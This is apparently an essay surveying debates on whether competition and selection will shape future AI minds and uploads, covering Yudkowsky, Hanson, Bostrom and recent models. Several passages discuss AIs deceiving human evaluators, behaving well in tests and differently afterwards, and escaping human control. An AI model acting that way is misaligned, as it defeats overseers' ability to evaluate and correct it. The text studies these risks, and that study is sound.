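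Both men saw evidence for their view in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. Leitl mentioned an evolved word-recognition circuit of about a hundred cells that no human engineer would have designed, because it exploited undocumented electrical effects in the chip. Yudkowsky agreed that the circuit exposed the weaknesses of human design. He compared human designs to Lego, orderly overall but weak in detail, and the evolved circuit to an arch of tightly packed splinters that is stronger in every part but upside down. He thought a superintelligence would get both the details and the overall plan right.

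Biology supports Leitl's view that evolution favours robustness, but only where mutation is common. Harris describes a model in which a very successful design can lose to a less successful one if most of its mutated offspring fail. If ten traits can mutate, a design that tolerates only changes about as large as a typical mutation needs about 75 times the peak fitness to compete with one that tolerates changes ten times as large. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. This pressure towards robustness would disappear among minds that copy themselves without errors.

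Yudkowsky also suggested that superintelligences might not vary in anything that matters. If one way of gathering computing power is far better than all the others, every superintelligence will choose it. Selection could not then act on that choice, though the minds could still differ in how well they defended the computing power they had gathered.

### Metzger's answers to seven conditions

Perry Metzger took up the same argument on SL4 in January 2004. He wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection occurs whenever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied with seven conditions for a noticeable amount of selection. The first came from Metzger, who disputed the other six.

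| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | Accepted |
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve; better-prepared minds will also destroy others |
| Competing types with heritable traits | Any change creates competing types |
| Substantial variation in those traits | It will arise with time, and differences in experience may be enough to start it |
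| Substantial differences in reproduction | Slight advantages lead to large changes in the long run |
| A correlation between the traits and reproduction | Crucial for DNA, but less of an issue when minds design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve |

Metzger called the growth of slight advantages the "compound interest effect". The table shows how many times more common a type becomes, relative to its competitors, if it leaves slightly more descendants than they do in every generation.

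| Advantage per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 14,000 | more than 10^41 |
| 100% | 1,024 | more than 10^30 | more than 10^300 |

A 1 per cent reproductive advantage has an enormous effect over 1,000 generations but a barely noticeable one over ten. Metzger was right that selection can work with small advantages or in few generations, but it cannot do both at once. In the Russian domestication experiments he cited, people chose which animals could breed, which made the differences in reproduction very large.

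A rare type takes longer to become common. If one mind in a million has the 1 per cent advantage, its type makes up about 2 per cent of the population after 1,000 generations and half after about 1,390, which is less than four years at one generation a day. A single new mutant usually disappears by chance before it can spread. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, put its chance of taking over at roughly twice its advantage, or 2 per cent here. A mind that designs a better successor can avoid this risk by making many copies at once.

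Metzger's answer about correlation is his weakest. If a trait has no correlation with reproduction, the covariance in Price's equation is zero and selection does not change the trait, however it arose. Descendants might still change, but through redesign by their parents rather than selection.

Yudkowsky wrote that selection uses up variation, and Metzger replied that he saw billions of species. Metzger's reply is better than it looks. Selection does use up variation in a population with no new variants, since the fittest type eventually replaces the rest, but the world is full of species because mutation keeps supplying new differences. Experience could do the same among software minds, because a copy can inherit what its parent has learned.

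### Growth without death

Whether natural selection requires frequent death depends on how long a population can keep growing. Metzger's example of single-celled organisms does not refute the requirement, because they die in great numbers even though they have no fixed lifespan. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky replaced "frequent death" with the frequent birth of a significant fraction of the population. Once the population can no longer grow, frequent births require frequent deaths, because newcomers need resources that others already hold.

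The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A population that starts with one member and never loses any can therefore double at most 266 times before it runs out of material. Over 266 generations, a 1 per cent advantage makes a type only 14 times more common than it would otherwise have been, compared with 21,000 times over 1,000 generations. If nobody dies or loses resources after the material runs out, selection stops.

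Variants with larger advantages spread much faster. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described nanomachines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disabled the circuit could make them multiply exponentially. The commenter also mentioned Hanson's space colonizers that burn up shared resources. They might be very rare at first but still dominate the frontier, without having evolved any new complexity.

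Selection can also continue without death if resources change hands. A mind that loses half its computers to a competitor has to run fewer copies, even if it survives. Resources could change hands through ordinary trade, or if the better prepared destroy the others, as Metzger expects.

### How accurately minds can copy themselves

The enzymes that copy DNA make about one error in 100,000 letters, according to Boudry and Friederich, and proofreading and repair remove at least 99 per cent of these errors. Yudkowsky's essay gives the final rate as 10^-8 per letter per generation, or about 30 changes in the three billion letters of one set of human chromosomes.

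A computer can test each copy of a mind's software against a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole original. If the checksum is 256 bits long, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing. Even if the minds made 10^50 copies and every first attempt was damaged, the chance that any damaged copy passed would be below one in 10^27. Copying errors would then be a negligible source of variation, unless the checking itself failed or someone tampered with it.

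Yudkowsky mentioned a related proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. Designers would encrypt the instructions inside every self-copying nanomachine so that changing one bit would scramble all the instructions. Almost any mutation would then produce a machine that did not work.

However, a machine can inherit errors that are not in its instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites a warning from C. Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky thought such faults would rarely help a machine reproduce. In his example, a missing atom lets a nanomachine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. After 266 doublings, its descendants would outnumber those of a normal machine by only about two parts in a million.

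*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* objects more broadly that a fully autonomous AI's code does not alone determine how it will function, because the AI also takes in information from a noisy world and acts on it. Two minds with identical code can have different memories and habits. Their owner could prevent these differences from building up by making every new copy from the same original, but the copies would lack whatever their predecessors had learned. A competitor whose copies kept that learning might do better.

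Exact copying also makes heredity perfect. It removes accidental variation, but a successful design can keep its advantages for as many generations as selection requires.

### Competition between designs

Yudkowsky uses corporations to show how much more design can do than selection. Corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new ones, but a new corporation may not resemble its parent for long. People design corporate features that would take hundreds of bits to specify, while the corporation's survival or bankruptcy adds only a few bits. Natural selection would need a long series of accurate copies to produce anything as complex.

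This is a good argument that intelligence, rather than selection, will create the complex features of future minds. Yudkowsky's 2007 list gives the conditions for selection strong enough to "produce complex adaptations", whereas his 2004 list gave the conditions for a noticeable amount of selection. Metzger needed only a noticeable amount, since he accepted that intelligence would guide much of the design and expected competition to affect which designs survived.

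Design does not remove that competition. Suppose two powers start with equal resources and copy their minds without error. One invests nearly everything in growth and expands by 10 per cent a year. The other spends more on art and expands by 8 per cent. After a century the first has about six times the second's resources, and after five centuries nearly 10,000 times. The typical mind now cares less about art than at the start, even though no mind has randomly mutated.

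The slower power could foresee this and redesign itself to invest more. It would then avoid shrinking, but art would still become less common, and sooner. Competition between designers can therefore have the same effect as selection, even if nobody dies. The powers could prevent this through an enforceable agreement to limit growth or guarantee one another's shares. A single power without rivals would not need such an agreement.

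The outcome also depends on what share of its resources a power must devote to growth. If a power can keep pace by devoting one millionth of its resources to competition, it can use the rest however it likes.

### Selfish machines or domesticated ones

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there will be many different AIs, developers will copy some more than others, and new ones will resemble old ones. He argued that competition between companies and between states would favour AIs that deceive, seek power and follow weak moral constraints. For example, an AI that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. Developers who refused to use such AIs would lose to those who did. Selection could also act very quickly, because AI generations could be very short.

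Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, and many breeds are obedient and gentle because people stopped aggressive animals from reproducing. Selection in nature usually favours selfishness because nobody chooses which animals reproduce, whereas the result of deliberate selection depends on what the people doing it want.

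According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, variation is undirected, changes are small, and individuals inherit only from their parents. AI developers plan changes, sometimes make large leaps, and copy ideas from one another, so the lines of descent become tangled. Selection affects a lineage less when its competitors can adopt its best features.

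They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition today's AIs are domesticated, since people decide which systems to build, copy and withdraw. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, because an army could select the most lethal ones, as some breeders select dogs for fighting.

Hendrycks's strongest reply is that companies under competitive pressure do not choose freely. Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI has many more uses, and therefore many more ways to fail, and that its developers understand much less about how it works. But breeders could select for behaviour they saw without knowing anything about DNA.

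Selecting AIs for good behavior works less well if they can work out what their designers want, because they could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that does this to protect itself must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to increase over many generations without the designers effectively selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

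They agree with Hendrycks that if feral AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would probably favour self-preservation and dominance. But they think superintelligent AIs would be more likely to direct their own evolution than to evolve blindly. That seems right for each AI's own design, but several such AIs could each plan their successors carefully and still be unable to control the competition between them, as in the case of the two powers.

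### A mathematical model of self-designing AIs

Harris, a researcher at University College London, gave a reason why deception could increase even if no program is selfish at the start. In his model, published in April 2026, each program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, but an AI may design something quite unlike itself, so Harris replaced the usual landscape of nearby variants with an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice.

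Fitness need not rise in this model. Each program in a line might have only one possible successor, which is less fit than its parent. In the long run, a program's success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose one program has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After ten generations, the second line is about 19 times as large as the first.

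Harris proved that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve each success while other descendants explore, and almost the entire population ends up close to the maximum. A weaker condition, that some offspring are at least as fit as their parent, does not guarantee that average fitness settles. Accurate copying therefore allows selection to succeed in this model, whereas Yudkowsky described it as an obstacle to evolution.

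Harris then assumed that a program's fitness is the sum of two independent parts, its real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators. Under the same two conditions, selection maximizes both. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 5, the population's fitness approaches 15, which requires the maximum of each. This can happen even if no program wants to survive, because evaluators give more computing power to programs that look better than they are. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs might still find ways to cheat the tests.

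The result depends on the two parts being independent. If deceptive programs were worse at designing capable successors, or if evaluators caught them and cut off their computing power, selection could favour honesty. The model also leaves out communication, alliances, the merging of programs, and how AIs might respond to what people or other AIs do. Because people control the computing power throughout, the model describes domesticated AIs in Boudry and Friederich's sense, not superhuman minds that own their computers.

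*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares blind and directed evolution after a change in the environment. In its model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only those who choose the right one reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members taking each action matches the probability that the action is right. If one action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a lineage splits evenly, it loses about 8 per cent of its growth per generation, and after 100 generations it is typically some 3,700 times smaller than if it had split 70/30.

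Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour is rare at first. Lineages that inherit what their members learn adapt faster if the learning is effective enough, and those that also generate and test several variants of themselves adapt faster still. But if they test the variants against the wrong target, more testing brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on how many descendants a lineage actually leaves, but the correction may be slow, and it cannot happen if every mind shares the mistake.

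## Where unrestrained competition would end

The effect of unrestrained competition on life depends on how cheaply minds can multiply. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that copying minds could become cheap enough to bring wages down close to the cost of running a computer.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson was writing about uploads, which are working copies of particular human minds that run on computers. He thought engineers might learn to copy a brain piece by piece before anyone understood it well enough to write a human-level AI. An upload needs no childhood or training, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them.

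His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She might agree to be copied if the copy would find life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs, it pays to make another, and each new copy lowers the wage. Even if most uploads refused to take part, a few willing ones could fill the profession. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

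Hanson later told Gizmodo that wages would fall until they covered only the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two capable uploads to compete for the job. If hardware costs $10,000 a year, training a lawyer costs $1 million and lasts ten years (so $100,000 a year, ignoring interest), and the extra pay is $1,000 a year, the lawyer's wage would be $111,000 a year.

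| Copies that share the training | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra pay | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $111,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

If the price of hardware then halves every two years, after a decade the hardware costs about $310 and the wage is about $1,300. Most of that wage is the extra pay, so uploads who will accept less extra pay get the work.

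Economic growth would not keep wages up for long. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. He thought a population of uploads might double in days. Even if the economy doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's projection of the next growth mode, a population that doubled every week would cut average income about a thousandfold in 20 weeks.

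AI has advanced much faster than brain copying, so uploads now seem unlikely to come first. But the wage argument applies to any workers that are cheap to copy. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar result for machines in general. At first, computers do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because people and machines complement each other. Once computers can do most jobs, they can replace people faster than they help them, and wages can fall.

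### The values that low wages select

More broadly, Hanson claimed that falling wages would change what minds want. Human values have changed slowly because a human generation takes decades. Uploads could copy themselves quickly and pass on their values exactly, and those who value life even when it is hard would make the most copies. Lenders would speed up this change by looking for capable people with extreme and flexible values, who would be the most likely to repay.

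Hanson expected attitudes to death to change too. Many people would refuse to create a copy that had a small chance of earning a fortune and a large chance of running out of money and losing its hardware. Others would see the copy's end as something like being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson thought selection would favour them. Children would become rare, since copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

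Selection would favor the lineages of uploads that earned the highest long-term return on everything they bought, including leisure. Uploads who copied themselves recklessly would become numerous for a while and then lose out. Selection would therefore not make uploads as poor as possible, because they would give up only the "frills" that did not pay for themselves.

The outcome therefore depends on how much of human life counts as a frill. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a society of uploads largely by analogy with how people behave now. A 2016 critique on the economics site Econlib objected that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of the book's details would be roughly backwards. This objection applies Hanson's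 own argument about selection and makes his friendlier picture harder to defend.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom considers what would happen if almost nothing that people enjoy gave them a competitive advantage. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more complex and worthwhile forms of life and will continue to do so. Past progress is weak evidence that it will continue. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone considering the evidence would be living on one of the others.

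In the scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and friendship, because these no longer help them multiply. Nonstop drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might maximize fitness.

In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, researchers learn to separate the parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard are more useful, so standards spread. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, then does the same with language, and finally hires a module to run its life. More efficient rivals gradually displace uploads who still do everything themselves. Eventually there might be only modules and huge networks of modules, and nothing that resembles a person. Most people think that a corporation has no feelings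 beyond those of the people in it. If the same were true of these networks, and the modules had no feelings either, a rich and highly intelligent society would contain nobody who could benefit from it.

This scenario depends on two premises that could easily be false. One is that minds work better in separate pieces. Bostrom admits that the most efficient unit might be about as large as a human mind, for example if a mathematics module worked only with a language module built to fit it. The evidence from AI so far is mixed. A single language model handles many kinds of work that separate programs used to do, but developers also connect it to calculators, search engines and other models.

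The other premise is that the resulting networks would not be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. All-Work-And-No-Fun doesn't depend on either premise, so it is the more robust scenario. Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He sees no strong reason to believe that competition leads to such outcomes by default, or that it doesn't.

Bostrom also considers the hope that play and art might survive as hard-to-fake signals. People and animals already do many things that look useless, such as dancing, and a peacock's tail is useful to the peacock precisely because a weak bird could not sustain one. Bostrom has three doubts. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would be a more efficient source of information than a display. And some displays have little value in themselves, such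 as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth.

### The discussion on SL4

When Bostrom announced the essay on SL4 in 2004, list members argued about whether consciousness puts a mind at a disadvantage. In a message of 1 October, Wilson argued that it does, because human experience depends on poor access to one's own mind, and a mind restricted to such experience would be substantially less efficient than an ideal reasoner with the same computing power. Jeff Medina disagreed, pointing out that blind people are no fitter than sighted people. He argued that when pain stops someone from thinking, the fault lies in how the mind connects pain to behaviour, not in the experience. Wilson answered that nobody could change those connections without changing the experience.

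Wilson's argument gives good reason to think human brains are inefficient, but much weaker reason to think every efficient mind would lack experience. He conceded that he didn't know whether a mind could keep its experience out of its main reasoning and still count as conscious.

Another member, Sebastian Hagen, wrote that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. This supports Bostrom's assumption that at least a few people would choose such a life, and a few are enough if they multiply faster. Hagen also doubted that inefficiency would matter in competition between civilizations, because one would probably reach superintelligence long before the other. Wilson replied that the danger came from competition within a single civilization. Without it, he wrote, being less efficient "just means that things take longer", and there would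 be no hurry.

Peter McCluskey asked why anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose this path. Wilson answered that a mind might remove something it valued and then be unable to notice the loss. This is a serious problem for any defence of these futures based on consent, because the minds that approve of the result are those the process has selected or altered.

### A race to colonize space

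Competition could be fiercest over resources that nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to settle the stars. Colonists launch "seeds" towards "oases", which are places with usable resources, such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce an earlier claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

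If each hop covers a distance x at speed v, and a colony spends a time s at each oasis before it launches, the lineage advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v)

A lineage that stays for less time at each oasis advances faster but has less time to build seeds. Suppose that the hops are ten light years long, that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that only one seed in a thousand survives, and that a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year. After ten years it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which about one survives, and the lineage advances at a third of the speed of light. A lineage that launched after nine years would average only half a survivor per colony and die out. One that stayed for a century at each oasis would advance at a twelfth of the speed of light, and after 12,000 years it would be 3,000 light years behind the lineage that stayed for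 ten years.

At the front of the colonization wave, therefore, colonies grow enormously and nearly all their seeds die. In Hanson's model, tougher seeds are so valuable that a million able to penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists take resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that would take too long to yield a return. Most of a colonized region could end up quiet and full of unused material, which might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations nearby.

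The model does not show that rapid expansion must prevent a good life afterwards. In the example, a colony that kept back the resources for one seed would launch 1,023 instead of 1,024, and could regrow to its former size in another ten years. Its descendants could then live there however they liked for as long as the resources lasted. Hanson expects those left behind to leave as soon as possible because he assumes they share the frontier's values. But selection at the frontier acts on how a lineage spreads, and lineages that launched equally well could differ in what they did next.

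Selection also needs many generations. Crossing 100,000 light years in ten-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that a civilization that settles distant targets directly passes through few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson listed property rights, coordination between colonies and slower waves of settlers among the things he had not modelled properly. Slower settlers could use what the first wave had left behind. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would still reach about half as much volume.

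In two versions of the model, colonists do best to launch only after growth at home has slowed, so the race and the selection Hanson describes would probably begin after a takeoff rather than during it.

### Hopes for a competitive future

Some contributors to the debate welcomed competition. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 collection, Chislenko described his ideal future as a "free-market Society of Mind" in which many minds with different goals coordinate without coercion. Unlike Leitl's ecology of programs, it would have elaborate safeguards. He wanted researchers to start working on contracts, secure communication and systems of many agents, because he thought the alternative might be a single, fragile "super-Borg".

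Chislenko also expected fixed identities to dissolve. Small, specialized units would join for a particular purpose and then separate, and he advised people to think of themselves as processes. This is very close to Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers, but Chislenko seems to have assumed that somebody would still be there to enjoy the result, which Bostrom questions.

Hans Moravec proposed separating people from the competition. In his scenario, as Vinge summarized it, the takeoff is soft, old-style humans get the Earth, and hard competition prevails everywhere else. The physicist Michael Nielsen had similarly suggested that superintelligences might have no more reason to fight people for resources than people have to fight bacteria. Vinge found this plausible, and imagined that the fastest minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star. But he worried about the "second and third rate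 superhumans" who would be left in the same places as people. Moravec's scenario would also need a guard strong enough to keep them off the Earth.

Hanson saw nothing bad in the uploads' poverty from their own point of view, if each copy considered its life worth living. They would be poor because they preferred many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a low income makes a life worthless, since most people in history have been poor. But it doesn't cover minds that never agreed to be copied. Hanson warned that thieves who stole one copy of an upload might torture millions of further copies into working as slaves.

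### Early wealth and property rights

People who never uploaded could do well in Hanson's scenario if they owned assets. Total wealth rises when wages fall, so someone with shares in land, companies and loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer. For example, a person with $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments would gain if the wages disappeared and the investment income grew tenfold. A person without investments would have no income left. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify, perhaps by trading part of their future wages for other assets, and suggested taxing uploads to compensate the losers. Econlib later quoted him as expecting that the few humans "who are not robots" might keep a high standard of living, while most of humanity's descendants lived near subsistence.

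Early ownership could be very unequal. In July 2000, Hanson argued on the Extropians list that companies would find it profitable to run uploads well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. The first uploads would then mostly be corporate projects and would take the best jobs before other uploads arrived. Robert Bradbury questioned when the hardware would become cheap enough.

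People whose property is secure can still see their share of the world's wealth shrink. Bostrom distinguishes minds in this position from minds that competitors drive to extinction. Suppose the economy doubles every four weeks, while a family that spends some of its income doubles its wealth every five weeks. After a year the family is about 1,350 times richer, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by five sixths. It can buy far more of anything that factories can make. If the price of land rises in line with the economy, however, it can afford only a sixth as much land. Biological people need space, food and sunlight, so a falling share could eventually threaten them even if nobody stole from them.

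Hanson argued that nobody would steal, because groups rarely revolt when they mix with everyone else and depend on the same laws. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, for example, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, borrow and trade alongside ordinary people. He also held that violence is more common between separated groups, which counts against Moravec's plan to give humans a planet of their own.

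Bostrom gives three reasons why markets might still fail to protect the minds he calls eudaemonic, which remain conscious and still enjoy life. More productive rivals could rob them, openly or by influencing legislation. Their values could drift, and their numbers would shrink unless at least as many minds drifted the other way. Finally, the survival of such minds benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they pay for it. If a million people each gain a hundredth of a cent from every dollar spent on it, the dollar does $100 worth of good, but the person who spends it gets almost none of that.

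### Gradual disempowerment

A more recent paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that a similar end could come without uploads, space travel or a sudden takeoff. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that rely less on people can outcompete those that rely on them more, and people lose the influence that came from being needed.

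The changes can reinforce one another. If most tax revenue comes from companies run by AI, for instance, a government has more reason to protect those companies than to please its voters, and it may write laws that make human workers even less important. None of this requires an AI to seize power or disobey its owner. In this argument, selection acts mainly on companies and governments rather than minds, and the process could begin while AI is still improving gradually.

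Critics of the argument usually ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems did what they wanted. People would still own the capital and have the vote, and they could ask an AI to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them resist. Retired people already keep property and political power without working. This objection is strong against any version in which people fail to notice the change, but weaker where everybody notices and acting alone would put them at a disadvantage, as when a company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't. The example of retired people is also less reassuring than it seems, because they live among workers who expect to retire too and who still run the courts and the police.

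States that live on oil revenue are perhaps the closest existing case, since they depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Several have been harsh autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one and saved much of the money for its citizens. Institutions that are already strong can evidently survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its government and army, so it has not faced the situation that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

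### Coordination between competitors

Owners, voters and colonists could all avoid the worst outcomes if enough of them acted together. Hanson (2008) wrote that whether our descendants strip their environment or live in it sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". In biology, coordination stops at a fairly small scale, where genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but the groups compete.

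Advanced minds might do better, because they could make promises they were unable to break. Bostrom imagines a war in which minds prove their loyalty by letting allies scan and alter their motives. The war would not necessarily set all the fun-loving minds against all the ruthless ones. Each coalition would bargain for members, and some fun-loving minds might join the winners on terms that protected them permanently. He regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that everyone could have agreed on at the start.

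A smaller group could protect its way of life alone if defence took far fewer resources than attack. It could then devote most of its resources to whatever it valued, even as faster-growing neighbours took everything beyond its borders. Bostrom doubted that any local power could do this for long against rivals that gave up everything except growth, and concluded that only a single authority over all of them could control the competition.

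## A single decision-maker as the end of selection

Bostrom had been working on this idea since 1998, when he called such an authority a singleton. Replying to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list on 8 September, he defined it as a power with no external competition, limited only by physics and "self-imposed standards". His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future".

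Yudkowsky had described a singleton as a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom thought this could be misleading, because a singleton could choose to contain a "tooth-and-claw ecology". On 22 November, in another disagreement with Yudkowsky, he added that a singleton need not have one mind and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. It would differ from other world orders mainly in its global efficiency, which would rule out wasteful contests such as Hanson's race to the stars. The thesis did not specify the singleton's goal. A singleton might, for example, let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

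Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, tightened the 1998 definition to a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world state on the edge of civil war has no external rival, so it fits the 1998 wording but not the later one, which requires the agency to be able to prevent internal threats too.

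A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Even a moral code might qualify, if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

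By 2005 Bostrom had dropped "non-distant" from his forecast. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually, partly because human societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. That trend is real but uneven, since empires have also broken up, which is largely why the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

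### Changing what selection favours

In his 2004 essay on evolution, Bostrom considered two ways to protect minds that enjoy life from minds that only multiply. The first was to prevent the latter from arising. He rejected this because minds change as they learn and combine, even if they copy themselves without error, and because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Preventing every such change might require a static society that banned experiments.

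The second way was to change which traits help a mind to multiply. In the earlier example, one power grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8 per cent because it spends more on art. If they start with equal resources, a yearly tax of about 0.9 per cent on the first, paid to the second, lets both grow by 9 per cent, so selection no longer acts on the love of art. Bostrom preferred taxes to bans because many of the minds that enjoy nothing would still do useful work.

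A local government could impose the same tax, but its resources would grow by 9 per cent a year while those of a neighbour that cared only about growth would grow by 10 per cent. If they started equal, the neighbour would have almost 100 times as much after five centuries. Selection would then be acting between governments. A singleton has no neighbours to outgrow it, so it can accept slower growth.

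### The track hypothesis

Bostrom had also considered what a singleton would do with its freedom. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, he argued that a superintelligence would have the values of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. It would not "revolt" and adopt a nobler purpose just because it was intelligent. He thought a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, though nobody would have a reason to build one that did.

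Advanced technology would let a single decision-maker make the world fit its values. Each set of values that the most influential people might plausibly hold defines an end-state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much as possible of what those values favour. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that the future contains a number of tracks, each leading to one of these end-states, and that events cannot leave a track once on it.

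Contrary to Vinge's view, the hypothesis makes the far future partly predictable, since a forecaster needs to know only whose values will prevail. Bostrom added that knowing this might still reveal little. For example, someone could be sure that the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible without knowing which physical structures produce the most pleasure, or what it would be like to live there.

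The track hypothesis works best for values that concern quantities, such as pleasure or park benches. The goal Bostrom suggested that November, letting everyone pursue their own ends without coercion, does not require any particular arrangement of matter. A world on that track would settle into a set of rules, but what people did under them could keep changing. The hypothesis also assumes that the dominant power has no rivals forcing it to spend its resources on competition.

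### Why Yudkowsky expected goals to converge

In 1998 Yudkowsky also expected a single power, but for a reason that made its creators' values irrelevant. He told Leitl that goals converge at high intelligence "just like pictures of the truth". Two astronomers who disagree about a star's distance will agree once both can measure it well enough, and he thought morality worked the same way.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky argued that imposed goals are unstable in a mind that keeps redesigning itself, because such a mind repeatedly re-examines its goals. An imposed goal has no deeper justification, so if it fails once it is gone for good, whereas the mind can always re-derive a goal that follows from the facts. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a level of intelligence at which rational goals are certain to win, at least for seed AIs that people could design. He rated wars between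 superintelligences "very slightly plausible". He gave the same rating to the last of his sixteen ways in which humans might go on living alongside superintelligences, which was that the superintelligences could have arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that people had programmed.

If every advanced mind wants the same thing, having separate minds is mostly wasteful. Yudkowsky asked on 19 November whether humanity needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking. He concluded that ideal efficiency required only one "Post-Singularity Entity" among all the races of all the universes. Individuals would survive only if moral concerns outweighed efficiency, or if barriers such as the speed of light prevented minds from working as one.

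Sandberg objected that a mind with one copy of each skill would be in trouble if that copy failed or was in the outer solar system when needed. In *SI* (short for superintelligence), Yudkowsky (1998) answered that five copies might be enough, instead of five billion. Sandberg also asked what the efficiency was for, and Yudkowsky replied, "Ya got me." The second objection was more damaging, because nobody can say which arrangement is most efficient without knowing its purpose.

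### How he gave the idea up

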